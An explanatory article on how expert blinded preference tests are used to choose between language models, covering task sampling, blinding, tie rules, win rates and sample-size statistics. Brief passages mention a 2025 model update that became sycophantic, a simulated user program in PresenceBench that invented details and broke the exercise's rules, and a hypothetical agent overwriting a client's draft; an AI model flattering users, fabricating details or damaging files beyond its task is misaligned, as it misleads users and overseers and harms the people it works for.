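# Expert preference tests for choosing between language models: design, reliability, cost and faster substitutes

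## What a preference test is and why teams use one to choose a model

An expert preference test is a way of choosing between AI systems by asking people who know the work which output they prefer. Suppose a company that sells software to law firms has to decide which of two language models should draft legal memos for its customers. It can give both models the same fifty assignments, but it cannot mark the drafts against an answer key, because there is no list of correct memos. Instead, it can show a practising lawyer both drafts of each memo, hide which model wrote which, and ask which draft is better. With enough memos and enough lawyers, the company can choose based on how often each model won.

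Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, uses preference tests to help choose models. *Scaling AI Evaluation Through Expertise* (Harvey, 2025) describes "A/B preference tests" in which experts see two anonymised answers side by side, in random order, and pick one. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, Harvey had experts compare it with the older GPT-4o inside a system that answers complex legal questions. Harvey used their feedback, which included separate ratings of each answer on a seven-point scale, to decide whether to move more work to the newer model. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025) describes a monthly contest between systems that Harvey set up later. Lawyers look at two outputs, say which they prefer or that they have no preference, and give their reasons, with no preset criteria. One purpose is to help Harvey decide which foundation model (the general-purpose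 model underneath a product) to use in each of its systems.

A preference test is a blinded comparison in which a person sees two outputs for the same task and says which is better. In an expert preference test, that person has worked professionally in the task's field. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one side wins, with a tie normally counting as half a win.

Each "side" in a preference test is a whole system, made up of the model, its prompt, tools and formatting, and retrieval, the step that fetches documents for the model to read. A lawyer's preference for one draft reflects all of these parts, so a good model can lose because of a clumsy prompt. Harvey has used side-by-side tests to refine prompt templates and citation handling as well as to compare models. Model selection therefore means choosing a model or a system version, and the test works the same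 way for both.

### Why open-ended work has no answer key

Much AI output can be checked automatically. A question about a company's third-quarter revenue has one correct figure, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, recommends automatic checks wherever possible. NVIDIA similarly advises in the documentation for its own voting tool that a team with correct answers and a metric for scoring against them does not need human judges.

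Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) lists assessing risk, drafting documents, thinking of arguments and advising on new law among the tasks too complicated for multiple-choice questions or any single set of criteria. Suppose a client wants a memo on whether it may end a supply contract early. One draft answers yes in the first line, gives its reasons in half a page and warns about the notice period. The other works through every plausible reading of the termination clause and concludes "probably". Both may state the law correctly. Which is better depends on how much risk the client will accept and how the supervising partner plans to use the memo, and a lawyer has a sense of both from practice.

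Other fields have the same difficulty. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on work products from 44 occupations, and its main measure is a blinded comparison by experts in the relevant occupation. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose that measure because the tasks are hard to grade automatically, and they note that expert graders often weigh structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that a definitive correct answer is "sometimes unattainable" for many complex tasks.

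The preference test avoids this problem because nobody has to write down in advance what a good memo is. The lawyer only has to recognise the better of two. However, the result is relative, so the winning memo may still be too poor to send.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, set out the difference in a small model of a single vote. Let *q_a* and *q_b* be the quality that the voter perceives in answers A and B, and let *r* be the lowest quality the voter will accept. Then:

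- A beats B when *q_a* > *q_b*.
- Both answers are unacceptable when max(*q_a*, *q_b*) < *r*.

The threshold *r* appears only in the second line, so a plain choice between A and B gives no information about it. A company that needs to know whether its memos are good enough for clients has to ask that separately or compare the model's work with a human professional's instead of another model's. GDPval compares model and human deliverables, which ties the win rate to a standard that people in the occupation already understand.

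### Three procedures that share a name

Harvey's term, "A/B preference test", can cause confusion because software companies have long used "A/B testing" for something else. Anthropic's guide uses "A/B testing" both for a human grading method and for comparing variants on real user traffic. Public voting sites run another kind of blind A/B comparison. These procedures have different judges and measure different things, so a result from one can't be assumed to hold for another.

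In an expert preference test, a professional compares two answers to a task that someone else selected. At Harvey, the tasks come from the company's own lawyers and from client partners. The test measures how professionals judge the work itself, on tasks the team chose to resemble the work it cares about.

On a public voting site, anyone who visits can act as a judge. The best-known site is Arena, which opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It began as an academic project and is now a business. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts its annualised revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million.

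A visitor to Arena types in any prompt. The site draws two models, sends both the prompt and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". If the visitor can't decide from the first answers, they can keep chatting until they see a difference. In the standard vote, they choose one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues, who built the site, asked for comparisons instead of scores because they saw no good way to hold so many voters to the same grading standard.

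To keep the vote blind, Arena counts only votes on anonymous models towards its rankings, according to its *FAQ*. This excludes votes from its Side by Side mode, in which visitors pick the two models themselves. A visitor could still ask a chatbot who made it, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker. They also gave more battles to pairs of similar strength, because the outcome was less certain and an extra vote gave them more information. A statistical model then turns the votes into one rating per system. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names and use the public's votes to choose among their own candidates before a launch.

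Arena's voters range from students and hobbyists to researchers and software developers, and each judges answers to their own question. They know best what they wanted, but if they needed to ask, they may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Arena measures the preferences of a broad, self-selected public on the questions they bring, and critics dispute how well those preferences reflect quality.

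An online A/B test gives different live users different versions of a product and compares what they do, such as whether they finish their tasks or come back the following week. Each user normally sees only one version, so nobody is asked to judge which is better. Anthropic lists measuring actual user outcomes as one of the method's strengths. But the test needs plenty of traffic and days or weeks to reach a firm result, covers only changes the company has deployed, and gives little insight into why one version did better. For the legal software company, it would also mean sending an untried model's memos to paying customers, who might use the product happily for months before anyone noticed a missed precedent.

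A/B tests can include a preference test. OpenAI described small A/B tests on live users in its account of a 2025 model update that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. These tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, usage patterns and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. The side-by-side comparisons are a preference test with users in place of experts.

### From handwriting samples to chatbots

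Psychologists and educators compared things in pairs long before language models existed. In 1927, Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to build a measurement scale from only judgments of "better" and "worse". His examples included lifted weights, shades of grey, children's drawings and handwriting. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had already used a similar procedure to scale handwriting and drawings, and Thurstone supplied the reasoning behind it.

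The argument starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. Ask someone on several occasions which of two handwriting specimens is better, and the answer will sometimes change. Thurstone supposed that each specimen makes an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. When two specimens are close in quality the impressions overlap and the verdicts split almost evenly. When they are far apart, one wins nearly always. The proportion of wins therefore reveals a distance. In the simplest version, where every specimen's impressions vary by the same amount and independently of the other's,

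*S*₁ − *S*₂ = √2 · *x*₁₂

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the quality scale, and the unit is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of one specimen's impressions. The term *x*₁₂ converts the share of votes for the first specimen into standard deviations on a normal curve, so the distance can be calculated without anyone giving either specimen a mark. A 50% share gives *x*₁₂ = 0, which puts both specimens at the same point. A 76% share gives about 0.71 and a distance of one unit.

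Thurstone first worked this out for a single observer who judges the same pair many times. Extending it to a group of people who each judge once required a further assumption, which he thought safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". A panel of lawyers in which half want short memos and half want exhaustive ones would be split in this way, and the resulting number would describe a compromise that none of them holds. Later in his career, in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the law's unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method still allows formal checks of internal consistency. Those checks can show that a set of verdicts fits together, but not whether the lawyers were judging legal soundness.

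Much current practice also relies on the claim that people compare two things more consistently than they score one. Writers often credit Thurstone with this idea, but his law does not depend on it. Chen and colleagues treat the claim as established, citing Thurstone and later psychologists. They explain that a judge scoring an answer out of seven has to remember a standard, which shifts with whatever they have seen recently, whereas a judge choosing between two answers can see both.

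In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a related model, which assigns each competitor a strength and uses these strengths to calculate the odds that one will beat another. Arena's ratings are based on this model. Machine translation researchers began using comparisons in the late 2000s, when the organisers of the field's annual evaluation campaign asked people to rank several systems' translations of the same sentence. They faced a smaller version of the memo problem, because a sentence has many acceptable translations.

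With chatbots, developers began using preferences for training as well as testing. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the second model rates highly. Chen and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues (2017) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) for this method. Other people's comparisons may thus have already shaped much of how a chatbot writes before a panel of lawyers tests it.

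### Proxies, iteration and final validation

Expert reading time is the bottleneck in preference tests. A team that changes its prompt several times a day cannot send every change to a panel of lawyers, and Harvey lists the delay between batches of expert review as one of the method's limits. So teams use proxies, which are faster or cheaper measurements that substitute for the experts' judgment.

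A common proxy is the model judge, a language model that grades one output or compares two. Another is the rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance, which either a person or a model judge can apply. Harvey writes a separate rubric for each BigLaw Bench task. An answer earns points for each required item it includes, such as the correct termination fee, and loses points for faults such as invented facts. The score is the net total divided by the points available.

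A team tests a proxy by comparing it with the experts' preference, which serves as the ground truth, or the standard for checking other measurements. The simplest comparison is agreement, which is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same pair, whether they are two lawyers or a lawyer and a model. Agreement between experts helps measure reliability, the extent to which repeated or independent judgements come out the same. Validity is whether the judgements measure the quality they are meant to measure. If five lawyers all prefer the more polished memo, their judgements are reliable, but they are not valid if that memo gets the law wrong and none of the lawyers checked.

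Teams usually use proxies and experts at different stages. During iteration, the repeated cycle of changing a system and measuring the effect, they rely mostly on proxies. Harvey, for example, runs a light set of automated checks every night on the day's code changes before they reach customers. In final validation, the last test before a team adopts or releases a system, expert judgment tends to decide. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for GDPval because expert grading is expensive, but they still recommend human expert comparison and do not regard the grader as a full substitute. De la Roche reports that the lawyers' votes at Harvey helped confirm a version of the company's assistant built mainly on GPT-5 before it went to customers.

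## How an expert preference test is designed and run

Most of the work in an expert preference test comes before anyone votes. The organiser chooses the tasks, produces the outputs, recruits the experts and decides what they will see. A mistake in any of these steps can make the worse model win.

OpenAI described the steps in unusual detail when it published GDPval in September 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to compare work by seven models with that of human professionals. Four of the models were OpenAI's own, so it had an interest in the outcome, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best.

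Two other tests were designed differently. Harvey's BigLaw Bench: Arena, which de la Roche introduced in November 2025, compares versions of Harvey's assistant with rival models, so the company is testing its own product. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a model answers better when it receives a short description of the user's state, such as how focused they are. The researchers work for Area 2 AI, which developed this kind of description.

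| | GDPval | BigLaw Bench: Arena | PresenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competes | A model's work and a human professional's | Harvey's systems, other models and sometimes humans | The same model with different information about the user |
| Tasks | 220 open tasks from 44 occupations | Hundreds of legal tasks | 30 scenarios |
| Judges | Experts in the task's occupation | Lawyers | Two outside raters, not described as experts |
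| Judges per pair | 3 | 3 to 10 | 1, plus a second on 20% of pairs |
| Possible answers | A ranking, with ties | Either output, or no preference | A, B or tie, with a correctness check |
| Explanation | Detailed written justification | Written reason | Scores for correctness and for fit to the user's state |

### Sampling tasks from real work

The results of a preference test mean little if its tasks don't resemble the work the system will do. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the occupations in them that consist mainly of computer work and have the highest total earnings. Professionals then turned their own past work into tasks, each with a request, a finished deliverable and often reference files.

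At least three people reviewed each task, and the average was five. One reviewer came from the same occupation and confirmed that a colleague could complete the task from the material supplied. This guards against tasks that only their author could do because the request leaves out something the author knows.

The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and the open subset has 220, five per occupation. The coverage is broad, but a law firm can learn little from five tasks about which model to use for its own drafting. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data or talking to other people.

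Its requests are also more complete than many real ones. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, dropping details such as where to find a figure in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A firm whose partners write two-line requests should therefore test models on requests that short.

Harvey uses tasks from its own lawyers and clients. This keeps the test close to how customers use the product, but it also means the company being tested helps choose the questions.

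Even a careful sample of tasks covers only part of a profession. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal work by preference and by rubric. They took 30 tasks from Harvey's collection, balancing them by practice area, type and apparent complexity. Sixteen tasks are transactional and 14 are litigation, but none covers criminal, family or immigration law, so a firm in those fields would need its own tasks.

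### Generating outputs under equal conditions

A better prompt or an extra tool can decide the result. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that told the model to check its work thoroughly, including by turning its files into images and looking at them. A company that tests a new model with a prompt it spent months tuning for its current one may be measuring how well the prompt suits each model.

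Identical conditions are not always possible or even desirable. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its ordinary user interface to use its new file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search, a tool for running code and some extra software libraries. This setup is reasonable for comparing how well the products work, but it gives weaker evidence about which underlying model is better.

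The organiser also needs to record exactly which version of each model produced the outputs, because a provider can change the model behind a name that has no version date. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues used undated names for three of their four models, and they acknowledge that this limits exact replication.

A model can answer the same request well once and badly the next time, so a single output may not reflect its usual quality. For GDPval, each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. This gave each model nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks.

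Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions of each draft at each of three quality levels, and every lawyer received a random version. This made the results less dependent on any one draft, but with a fixed number of votes, more varied outputs also mean that fewer judges see the same pair. Overlaps occurred only three times among 1,530 preference judgements, too few to calculate agreement on identical pairs.

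### Recruiting and screening the experts

GDPval's professionals needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also needed a record of promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants went on to contribute tasks.

Patwardhan and colleagues set out these requirements for the task writers. They describe the graders only as "additional occupational experts" from the relevant field. Screening the graders matters at least as much, because their votes determine the win rates, but the paper gives less detail about it.

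A qualified professional can still be the wrong judge for a particular task. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study had between 3 and 35 years' experience, with a median of 10, and could skip tasks outside their field. They skipped one memo, about employee share awards in a merger, 19% of the times it came up. If they had been unable to skip it, some votes on it would have come from lawyers who knew little about the subject.

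Some organisers test their judges before judging begins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a study that used ratings of single answers, required raters to match at least 80% of expert ratings on practice questions. Such a test catches people who have misunderstood the instructions, but in a preference test it could also remove a competent lawyer who values brevity more than the organiser does. Organisers can avoid much of this problem by using practice pairs in which one output contains a clear error.

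The organiser also has to make sure that the judgement is the expert's own, or a company may end up paying for a chatbot's opinion. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from more than 6,400 people to train AI systems. The researchers required relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for code. They let people check facts on the internet but banned language-model tools.

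### Hiding the systems and randomising the sides

An expert who knows which model wrote a draft may judge it by the model's reputation. GDPval's organisers therefore gave graders unlabelled deliverables and removed model names from the filenames. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may still have recognised some models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

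They could have edited out these clues but left style and content alone. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses models as judges, instead strips out distinctive formatting and style where possible. For professional work, that can remove part of what the expert should be judging. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well in GDPval on document formatting and slide layout, and a test that removed the formatting would have hidden that advantage.

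Blinding is therefore usually partial. The risk of bias is greater when one of the outputs is human-made, as in GDPval, because an expert who recognises the AI's work may have strong feelings about AI doing their job. An organiser can check for this by asking experts, after they vote, which system they think produced each output. If those who guess correctly vote differently from the rest, recognition may be affecting the result.

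Harvey has said that its earlier preference tests used anonymised answers in random order. De la Roche mentions neither precaution when describing the Arena. Both matter when a company's own product is competing, so the Arena's results would be easier to trust with a clear statement that both were used.

The position of a response on the screen can also influence votes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), people favoured the second response by a margin of 5.1%, although stronger models may have appeared second more often. Wang and colleagues later found almost no average preference for either position in a larger collection. The effect is small, but it could matter in a close comparison. If two systems were equally good, a five-point gap between positions would give 52.5% of the votes to the system always shown in the favoured position.

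Model judges can be much more sensitive to order. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), not balancing the order introduced a bias 1.23 times as large as the median difference the evaluation was meant to detect.

Randomising the sides stops position from consistently helping one system, but it doesn't measure how strongly position affects the judges. To measure this, *PARIKSHA* (2024) showed 10% of its pairs a second time with the sides swapped. On average, human judges gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

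### Choosing the answer options

Yang and colleagues required their lawyers to choose one of the two drafts. A forced choice stops people from avoiding a difficult decision, but a lawyer who sees no difference must pick one anyway, perhaps for a heading or a turn of phrase. GDPval, PresenceBench and Harvey's test allow a tie.

How often experts declare a tie depends on the question. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts comparing AI-written research ideas declared a tie in about 11% of comparisons of overall quality but 19% of comparisons of significance. Judges can also prefer one of two outputs that have the same score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with the same helpfulness score.

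An ordinary tie doesn't show whether both outputs were excellent or both were useless. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, replaces the tie with two options, "both good" and "both bad". For the company choosing a legal drafting model, a high share of "both bad" votes would be a reason to adopt neither.

Some tests also measure how strong the preference is. Wang and colleagues used six options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no tie in the middle. They added a separate option for cases where neither response was valid.

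These labels carry useful information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a check on the same data that compared one person's verdict with those of the others. When the others all favoured the same response, the remaining person was more likely to agree if the others' preference was stronger.

However, different groups may use the scale differently. Wang and colleagues hired one firm's annotators for general, science and coding questions, and another firm's for questions in other languages. The first group tended to choose "better", while the second more often chose "slightly better". The firms may have trained their annotators differently, or the second group's questions may have been easier. Either way, organisers should be cautious about comparing the strength of preferences between groups.

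Without a strength scale, a narrow win counts the same as an overwhelming one. De la Roche acknowledges this limit in Harvey's rankings. Patwardhan and colleagues addressed it for GPT-5 by sending a sample of its losing deliverables to other experts, who rated how serious the failures were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% rated catastrophic. A law firm might reject a model over such catastrophic failures even if the model won most of its comparisons.

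### Asking for reasons

A vote shows which output won but not what to fix. GDPval's graders also wrote detailed justifications, which the organisers sorted by theme. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, which led to a prompt that raised its win rate.

Harvey sorts its lawyers' reasons into four main categories: alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence. In De la Roche's example, a lawyer prefers an answer because its citations helped them check the reasoning, and also likes its bold headers. Harvey records trust as the strongest reason and presentation as another. The categories can show strengths that are not visible in the vote alone. For example, "deep research" models, which write long and detailed answers, often lose at Harvey but regularly do well on intelligence.

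Having to write a reason also makes it harder for experts to click through without reading the responses. Wang and colleagues asked for only 10 to 50 words, which adds little work to each comparison. But people don't always know what swayed them. For example, a lawyer may mention the citations when the layout made the difference.

Detailed questions can also influence a rater's overall vote. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* had raters submit their overall vote first and locked it before showing them questions about particular qualities of the recordings, so they couldn't change the vote to match their later answers.

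### Assigning overlapping raters

Experts differ in strictness and taste. In a side-by-side comparison, the same expert judges both outputs, so a strict expert is strict with both. When a test compares more than two systems, however, the results can depend on which expert judges which pair. If an expert who likes short memos compares system A with B, and one who likes long memos compares A with C, the results for B and C partly reflect the experts' preferences about length.

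Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated many small studies by drawing different subsets of nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They then measured how often all the clear differences between systems in one study pointed the same way in another.

Riley and colleagues recommend having the same person rate every system's translation of a given text, which made results more stable. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) does this with three raters for each document. Riley and colleagues also recommend giving each rater an equal share of the work.

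Riley and colleagues also found that, on a fixed budget, rating more texts once was better than rating half as many twice. GDPval instead used three graders for each output. The right choice depends on whether results vary more between tasks or between judges. Riley and colleagues warn that other kinds of evaluation may differ from theirs, in which translators marked errors in one translation at a time. Experts may well disagree more about legal memos than about translation errors.

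At least two experts need to judge some of the same pairs, because otherwise the organiser can't tell whether they agree. In PresenceBench, one rater judged each pair and a second independently judged 120 of the 600, which required fewer ratings than having both judge every pair. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues used the second ratings only to measure agreement, so the main result for each pair rests on one person's opinion. With only two raters, one person's unusual taste could affect a large part of the study.

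Harvey asks three to ten lawyers to review each pair. Five systems make ten possible pairs, so 100 tasks with five lawyers per pair require 10 × 100 × 5 = 5,000 votes, each with a written reason.

### Setting the rules before the votes arrive

Every test produces some bad records, such as a vote cast by accident or a timer left running overnight. An organiser who decides what to exclude after seeing the results can easily find fault with the votes against the model they favour.

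Yang and colleagues found 56 records in which a lawyer had apparently spent more than 30 minutes on one judgement. The longest lasted 3,244 minutes, or more than two days. They left these records out of their time calculations but kept the verdicts, since a lawyer who left a browser tab open may still have chosen well.

Wang and colleagues filtered much more heavily. They dropped every comparison in which anyone had called both responses invalid. For the rest, they kept the three verdicts that agreed most closely, and discarded the comparison if those three still differed widely. They partly credit this filtering for the high agreement in their data. It makes sense for training data, because contradictory examples can interfere with learning. In a test for choosing a model, the same rules would remove the memos that experts found hardest to judge and make the experts seem to agree more than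 they did.

The test also needs a rule for failed outputs. *A Consensus-Based Framework* leaves a model out of the comparison for any prompt it fails to answer, and acknowledges that this may bias the results. A model that fails on difficult tasks would then be judged only on the easier ones. In GDPval, Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files, and these failures are listed among the reasons they lost. A company choosing a model should normally count a missing output as a loss.

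The organiser must also decide what counts as a win. In PresenceBench, raters scored each response for correctness and for how well it suited the user's state, then chose A, B or a tie. A preferred response earned no credit if it failed on correctness. In a legal test, this rule would stop a well-written memo from winning if it got the termination clause wrong and the lawyer noticed the mistake.

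Arroyo Gallego and colleagues decided in advance which comparisons to make and the margin below which they would treat two models as tied. Their raters still agreed much less about which response was better than about whether each was correct. The researchers suspect that the rule for choosing between two responses judged correct was unclear. They plan to settle the rule and test it on practice pairs before the next study.

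The way ties are counted can also change the final decision. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. Suppose a new legal model wins 45 comparisons out of 100, ties 15 and loses 40. It scores 45% if only wins count, 60% if ties count as wins, and 52.5% if a tie counts as half a win. A company that requires "at least 50%" would reject the model on the first figure and adopt it on either of the others. The company should decide how to count ties, and what score would justify a switch, before the first vote.

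### When the output is a set of files, a website or an agent run

Judges need to open files in the software that a client would use, because a spreadsheet or slide deck may look different elsewhere. Before Patwardhan and colleagues improved GPT-5's prompt, more than half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares, which an expert reading only the extracted text would have missed. Judges also need enough time to inspect the files. GDPval's graders took more than an hour per comparison on average.

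Experts have to use a website or game to judge it. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, note that a game's code can compile even though the characters move wrongly or the game freezes between scenes. They collected votes by members of the public on Arena's site for comparing AI-built web applications, and kept only those from people who had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes using the two websites. The minimum excludes anyone who voted after a glance at the home page.

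Chi and colleagues also removed ties and any websites that failed to build. This suited their study of how well automated judges predict people's choices, but a company choosing a coding model would want to count the broken websites.

In Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), 68 professional designers cast 4,311 blind votes on websites based on 33 real client briefs. The entries included a human designer's work, which won 74% of its comparisons, compared with 90% for an unreleased system called Gestalt and 73% for Claude Fable 5.2.

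Conversations are harder to compare because each reply affects what the user says next. In six PresenceBench scenarios, the user's three messages were scripted, which kept the conditions equal but meant that the user never reacted to the answers. In another six, a program played the user and could react. An audit found that the program had invented details and broken the rules of the exercise, so Arroyo Gallego and colleagues discarded its data on how quickly conversations reached a solution. They kept the human ratings of those conversations and, as a check, repeated the analysis without them. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both models the same conversation history and asking people to judge only the next reply.

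An AI agent may spend hours searching the web, editing files and sending messages before it delivers anything. GDPval's graders compared the finished deliverables. This works well when only the deliverable matters, but graders would not see that an agent had overwritten a client's earlier draft while writing an excellent memo. Where such actions matter, both agents should start from identical copies of the files, and the experts should see what each agent changed as well as what it delivered.

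## From votes to a decision: win rates, rankings and sample size

After the votes are counted, one system usually has more wins than the other. The organiser then has to work out whether it would win again with new tasks and new experts, or whether its lead was due to chance.

### The win rate and its margin of error

If a system wins *W* comparisons out of *n* and ties *T*, then:

win rate = (*W* + *T*/2) / *n*

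The legal model that won 45 comparisons, tied 15 and lost 40 has a win rate of 52.5%. Another hundred memos would have given a slightly different figure, so the organiser should report a confidence interval too. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true win rate in 95% of tests. To calculate it, the organiser scores each comparison as 1, ½ or 0 and finds the standard deviation *s* of these scores:

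interval = win rate ± 1.96 × *s* / √*n*

In this case *s* is 0.46, and the interval runs from 43.5% to 61.5%. The company now knows that neither model is far ahead, but not which one is better.

The formula works because averages of many independent scores roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a model wins ten comparisons out of ten, *s* is zero and the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. A Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every win rate as equally likely and then takes account of the votes, runs from about 72% to just under 100%.

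### How many comparisons a test needs

The organiser can calculate in advance how many comparisons a test needs. The usual standard is a 5% chance of wrongly finding a winner when the systems are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting the better system when it is better by a specified amount. The second figure is called the test's power.

Suppose the comparisons are independent and never end in a tie. If the systems are equal, the result varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. The test declares a winner when the result is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the better system's true win rate is *p*, the results vary around *p* instead, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*))/√*n*. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, *p* has to be 0.84 of these standard errors beyond it:

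*p* − 0.5 = 1.96 × 0.5/√*n* + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))/√*n*

Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,600 |

Halving the gap between the true win rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. A company that has one lawyer judge each of 50 memos has a good chance of detecting a preference for a model that wins 70% of the time, but less than a one-in-three chance if the true win rate is 60%. Most expert tests are therefore too small to detect the improvements of a few points that a team might get from a better prompt.

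Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, checked how often real models are this close. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, six (18%) had win rates within ten points of 50%. The typical pair in this group needed about 500 votes for 90% power. On a site where voters compare code and can run it, 41% of pairs were this close. A company choosing between two leading models, or two versions of its own prompt, can expect close contests more often than in the Arena sample.

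Lee's calculations leave out ties. If 15% of comparisons end in a tie, it takes about 920 comparisons to get 783 with a winner. Disagreement among experts also pulls the win rate towards 50%, which raises the number needed.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the size of the difference. In one of Lee's examples, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the full test would need about 731 votes. But the confidence interval for that pilot result runs from roughly 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be 60 votes or many thousands. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest improvement that would justify switching models, and to use the pilot mainly to find problems with the instructions.

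If the budget is too small, Lee suggests using curated tasks. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, results varied less across prompts than they did on Arena. But the median win rate was also slightly closer to 50%, so curation did not clearly make the models easier to separate. Curation can also make the tasks less like the company's real work.

An inconclusive test doesn't show that two systems are equally good. This matters when a company wants to replace an expensive model with a cheaper one that is "no worse". *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) treats the choice as having three possible answers: better, worse, or unchanged within a stated tolerance. If the company accepts a win rate as low as 45% for the cheaper model, the whole confidence interval has to lie above 45%. Even if the two models are equal and the observed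 win rate is exactly 50%, this takes about 385 independent comparisons.

### Votes on the same task are not independent

Suppose one model misreads the termination clause in a memo. If nine lawyers compare that memo with the other model's, most will probably vote against it. Their votes are good evidence about this memo but weak evidence of how the model will do on the next one.

The design effect measures how much information is lost. Let *m* be the number of votes per task and *r* the correlation between votes on the same task. If *r* is 0, votes on the same task are no more alike than votes on different tasks. If *r* is 1, they are always identical. Then:

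design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

effective votes = total votes / design effect

Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for GDPval. If *r* were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, and each model's 1,980 votes would be equivalent to about 580 independent ones. Adding graders would help little, because with 220 tasks the effective number of votes cannot exceed 220/0.3, or about 730. Adding tasks would raise this limit.

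After the test, the organiser can calculate the standard error from the votes without having to assume a value for *r*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores of two different votes on the same task, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers all such pairs, counting each in both orders. When votes on the same task tend to agree, the sum is positive and the interval widens.

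The correlation can be much lower than 0.3. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared stories by different models, and *r* for their overall preference was only 0.030. At that level, nine votes per task would give a design effect of 1.24. But the votes varied more between readers than between story pairs in 12 of the 18 analyses.

Votes from the same expert can be related. Suppose five lawyers each judge the same 40 memos, and the new model wins 80%, 70%, 60%, 45% and 45% of their votes. Its overall win rate is 60%. Treating the 200 votes as independent gives an interval of 53% to 67%, which looks like a clear win. But if the company wants to know what lawyers in general would prefer, its sample size is five, and the interval runs from about 41% to 79%.

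Resampling, or bootstrapping, is a practical way to account for this. To resample by task, a program draws tasks at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original test. It keeps all the votes on each drawn task and recalculates the win rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To resample by rater, the program draws experts instead and keeps all of each expert's votes. The story study did both, with 10,000 repetitions each. Resampling by rater is unreliable when there are few raters, because the program keeps drawing the same people.

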